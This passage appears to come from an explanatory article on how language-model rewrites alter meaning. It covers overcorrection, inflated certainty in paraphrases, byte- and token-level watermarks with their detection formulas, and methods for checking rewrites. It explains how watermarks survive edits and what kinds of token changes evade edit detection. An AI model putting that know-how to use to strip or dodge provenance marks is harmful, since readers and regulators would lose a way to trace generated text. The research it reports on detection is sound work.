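A control would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could reverse a draft's conclusion by changing a few words, and separately rewrite the draft in formal language without changing any of its claims. If the formal version measured as further from the original, as it probably would because far more of its words would be different, the measure would be mostly detecting style.

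The study's numbers fit this suspicion. With one embedding model, the average shift was about 0.04 to 0.05 for grammar edits and 0.23 to 0.35 for the rewrites the researchers called minimal. But a grammar edit had reversed a student's argument, and a low average can easily hide a few such reversals.

### Stronger models and stricter instructions

The three models in the essay study were small, but later tests found that larger models also change too much when the instruction is loose. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, had seven models correct sentences by English learners and compared the edits with human corrections. Precision is the share of a model's edits that people also made, and recall is the share of the human corrections that the model also made.

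Claude Opus 4.6 had a precision of 57.6% and a recall of 51.1% when asked simply to fix the errors. When the researchers told it to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, precision rose to 70.2% but recall fell to 30.7%. Under the stricter instruction, Opus made far fewer unnecessary changes but left more real mistakes in place.

Better instructions can help more. On a separate test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a precision of 82.3% when each request included examples, detailed rules and 15 sentences. Giving a model more sentences at once also makes it edit a smaller share of them. Gemini left 33.8% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 50.5% when it received 120 together. Many of the edits that don't match the human corrections only swap one acceptable phrase for another, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the edit distorted the meaning.

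Strong models differ considerably in how much unnecessary editing they do. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on damaged programs, GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting repaired 82.3% of them, but its unnecessary changes were more than four times as large as those of Claude Opus 4.7.

Laban and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 preserved less of a document's content when it had basic file-editing tools than when it had to write the whole document out again. After 20 edits, its documents scored 68.3% for preserved content with the tools and 71.5% without them. The model often wrote files out in full even when it had the tools, so a better set-up might give a different result.

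The strength of a claim is especially easy to lose in a rewrite. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models, most of them small, paraphrased 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. It found a difference in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases, depending on the model, and in 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

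One medical report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. This is the same kind of error as changing "may approve" to "will approve", and a doctor might act on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive paraphrases.

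The exact rates depend on a judgement that people often disagree on. When 129 people compared 240 pairs of sentences, Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human verdict better than a typical individual did, so it was a reasonable judge, but some readers would probably not notice many of the shifts it counted. The disagreement wouldn't by itself produce a lean towards greater certainty, but a judge that wrongly rated smoother sentences as more confident could.

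### Watermarks as biased word choice

Watermarks make use of the same freedom in wording that paraphrasing tries to scramble. In the common type that Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, build on, a secret key selects a list of favoured tokens at each step, and the software raises their scores. If s_w is the score of token w, and g_w is 1 for a favoured token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

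P(w) = e^(s_w + δg_w) / Σ e^(s_v + δg_v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and δ sets the strength of the watermark. In the invented figures from the start, "large" was eight times as likely as "big". If only "big" is on the list and δ is 2, its odds against "large" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the two words become almost equally likely. But if the model is 99.9% sure of a token, the same boost gives all the alternatives together a probability of at most 0.7%. A watermark therefore does most of its work where the model was undecided, which is why the text can still read normally.

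The watermarking rule doesn't depend on meaning. If the model gives "may" and "will" similar probabilities, the watermark can change which one appears as easily as it can with "large" and "big". Readers of a new text won't notice, because the model might have written either word anyway. In a rewrite of someone else's text, the same change could introduce an error. Watermarks are therefore good evidence that software can bias many word choices inconspicuously, but not that it can identify which choices leave the meaning unchanged.

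According to *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026), Gemini and Claude already watermark their output through their choice of tokens, and the European Union's AI Act has required generated output to carry a machine-readable mark since August 2026. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a detector built for one model's tokens generally fails on another's. Wang and Li instead base their watermark on bytes, the units in which computers store text (one per letter in English). The key gives each byte a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the bytes before it, and the model favours tokens whose bytes have high numbers.

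In text without the watermark, these numbers average about 0.5. If a text has m distinct scores with an average of ū, the detector calculates

z = √(12m) × (ū − 0.5)

With 1,200 scores and an average of 0.53, z is 3.6, a value that about one unmarked text in 6,000 would reach by chance. The signal is spread across the whole text, so ordinary corrections weaken it only gradually. If an editor without the key changed a tenth of this text, the average would fall to about 0.527 and z to about 3.2, or slightly lower because each change also affects the scores of the next few bytes. Wang and Li report that their mark also remains detectable after another model rewrites the text, if that model uses the same scheme and so adds the mark again.

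Because the watermark is this durable, someone can change "may" to "will" in a watermarked text and the detector will still attribute the whole text to the model. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a watermark that can show where a text was later changed. In its simplest form, the key divides all tokens into groups A and B, and the software favours each group in turn. A checker then slides a small window along the text and looks for breaks in the alternation.

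Deleting one token usually leaves two tokens from the same group side by side, which the checker can detect. Replacing a token breaks the alternating pattern only if the new token belongs to the wrong group, and deleting two neighbouring tokens can leave the pattern intact. A version with four groups in a repeating order of eight misses fewer of these changes. Xie and colleagues report strong results for changes of one to six tokens, though they used two old, small models.

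The checker can flag a change in wording but can't identify its effect on the meaning. It flags "big" in place of "large" as readily as "will" in place of "may", so a reader still has to decide whether either change matters, and may be unable to do so without the original text.

### Checking a rewrite

When the original is available, the easiest check is to ask a model whether the two versions mean the same thing. Such judges' scores varied widely in the tests of equivalence, and a full rewrite makes the task harder. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed the strength or scope of one claim in each of 80 passages, for example from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four models judged each passage with only that change, then a version in which Gemma 4 had also reworded all the other sentences. They judged the reworded version twice, once with ordinary instructions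 and once with a checklist of things to compare, such as qualifications, frequency and scope. The correct answer was always that the meaning had changed, because every version contained the altered claim.

| Judge | Approved with only the change | Approved after rewording | Approved after rewording, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
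| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The altered sentence was identical in all three conditions, so the judges had the same evidence against it each time. The rewording may have given them more reasons to reject the passages, because 20 of the 24 rewrites that Kaliutau reviewed contained another possible change of meaning. In one case, DeepSeek mentioned a change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage. Its standard was too loose, and the checklist corrected that.

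The checklist may also make judges reject good paraphrases, as the strict judge did in the invented example. Kaliutau's test included no fully faithful paraphrases, so the rate of such rejections is unknown. But with the checklist, GLM rejected about 10% of the passages whose only change was an added heading.

A judge of this kind checks for changes in content, and only at the level of detail set by its instructions. It compares one pair at a time, so it can't detect a pattern that exists only across thousands of sentences.

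A second method is to extract the claims from the original and check that each one appears in the rewrite. Checking the rewrite's claims against the original also catches additions. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, this method identifies which claim is missing. But the extracted claims must include their qualifiers. If the original says a committee "may approve" a grant, and the extracted claim only links the committee and the grant to approval, a rewrite that says "will approve" will pass.

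For documents with a regular structure, an ordinary program can do the comparison. Laban and colleagues wrote one for each of their 52 fields. The program for recipes separates ingredients, steps and tips, treats 200 g and 0.2 kg as equal, and lowers the score if an amount changes. General measures of similarity, including a GPT-5.4 judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in these programs' scores. This method would be much harder to apply to essays, which have no fixed list of parts.

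Human readers can notice tone and implications that a list of claims leaves out, but they disagree too much about how certain a statement sounds for one reader to settle a close case, so a check needs several. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs written by models. Expert readers tended to prefer the writers' versions to versions edited by models, and both to the unedited text. However, some edits deliberately changed the meaning. In a paragraph about a restaurant, one writer replaced a stock description of the noise with a fortnightly dinner between a father and daughter, and added that the mother had died. Asking readers which version they prefer rewards that change, so readers checking for faithfulness should be asked whether the meaning stayed the same.

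None of these comparisons can show whether a rewrite affects outcomes. To test that, researchers have to give both versions to a model and compare the results, allowing for randomness and for the model's sensitivity to harmless changes in wording. For example, paraphrased chains of thought mostly passed a judge's check, but the models did slightly worse on maths after the paraphrasing. An unchanged result is only weak evidence that a rewrite kept the meaning if the task never depended on the altered words.

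Researchers can use a classifier to test for a leftover pattern if they know what to look for. Uluslu and colleagues used one to measure how much trace of the writers' native languages remained. If nobody knows what the pattern is, a developer can train one copy of a model on the original text and another on the rewrite, then compare their behaviour. This is the only one of these checks that can reveal a training effect directly, but it is also the most expensive. It can still miss a trait if no one asks the trained models a question that reveals it.
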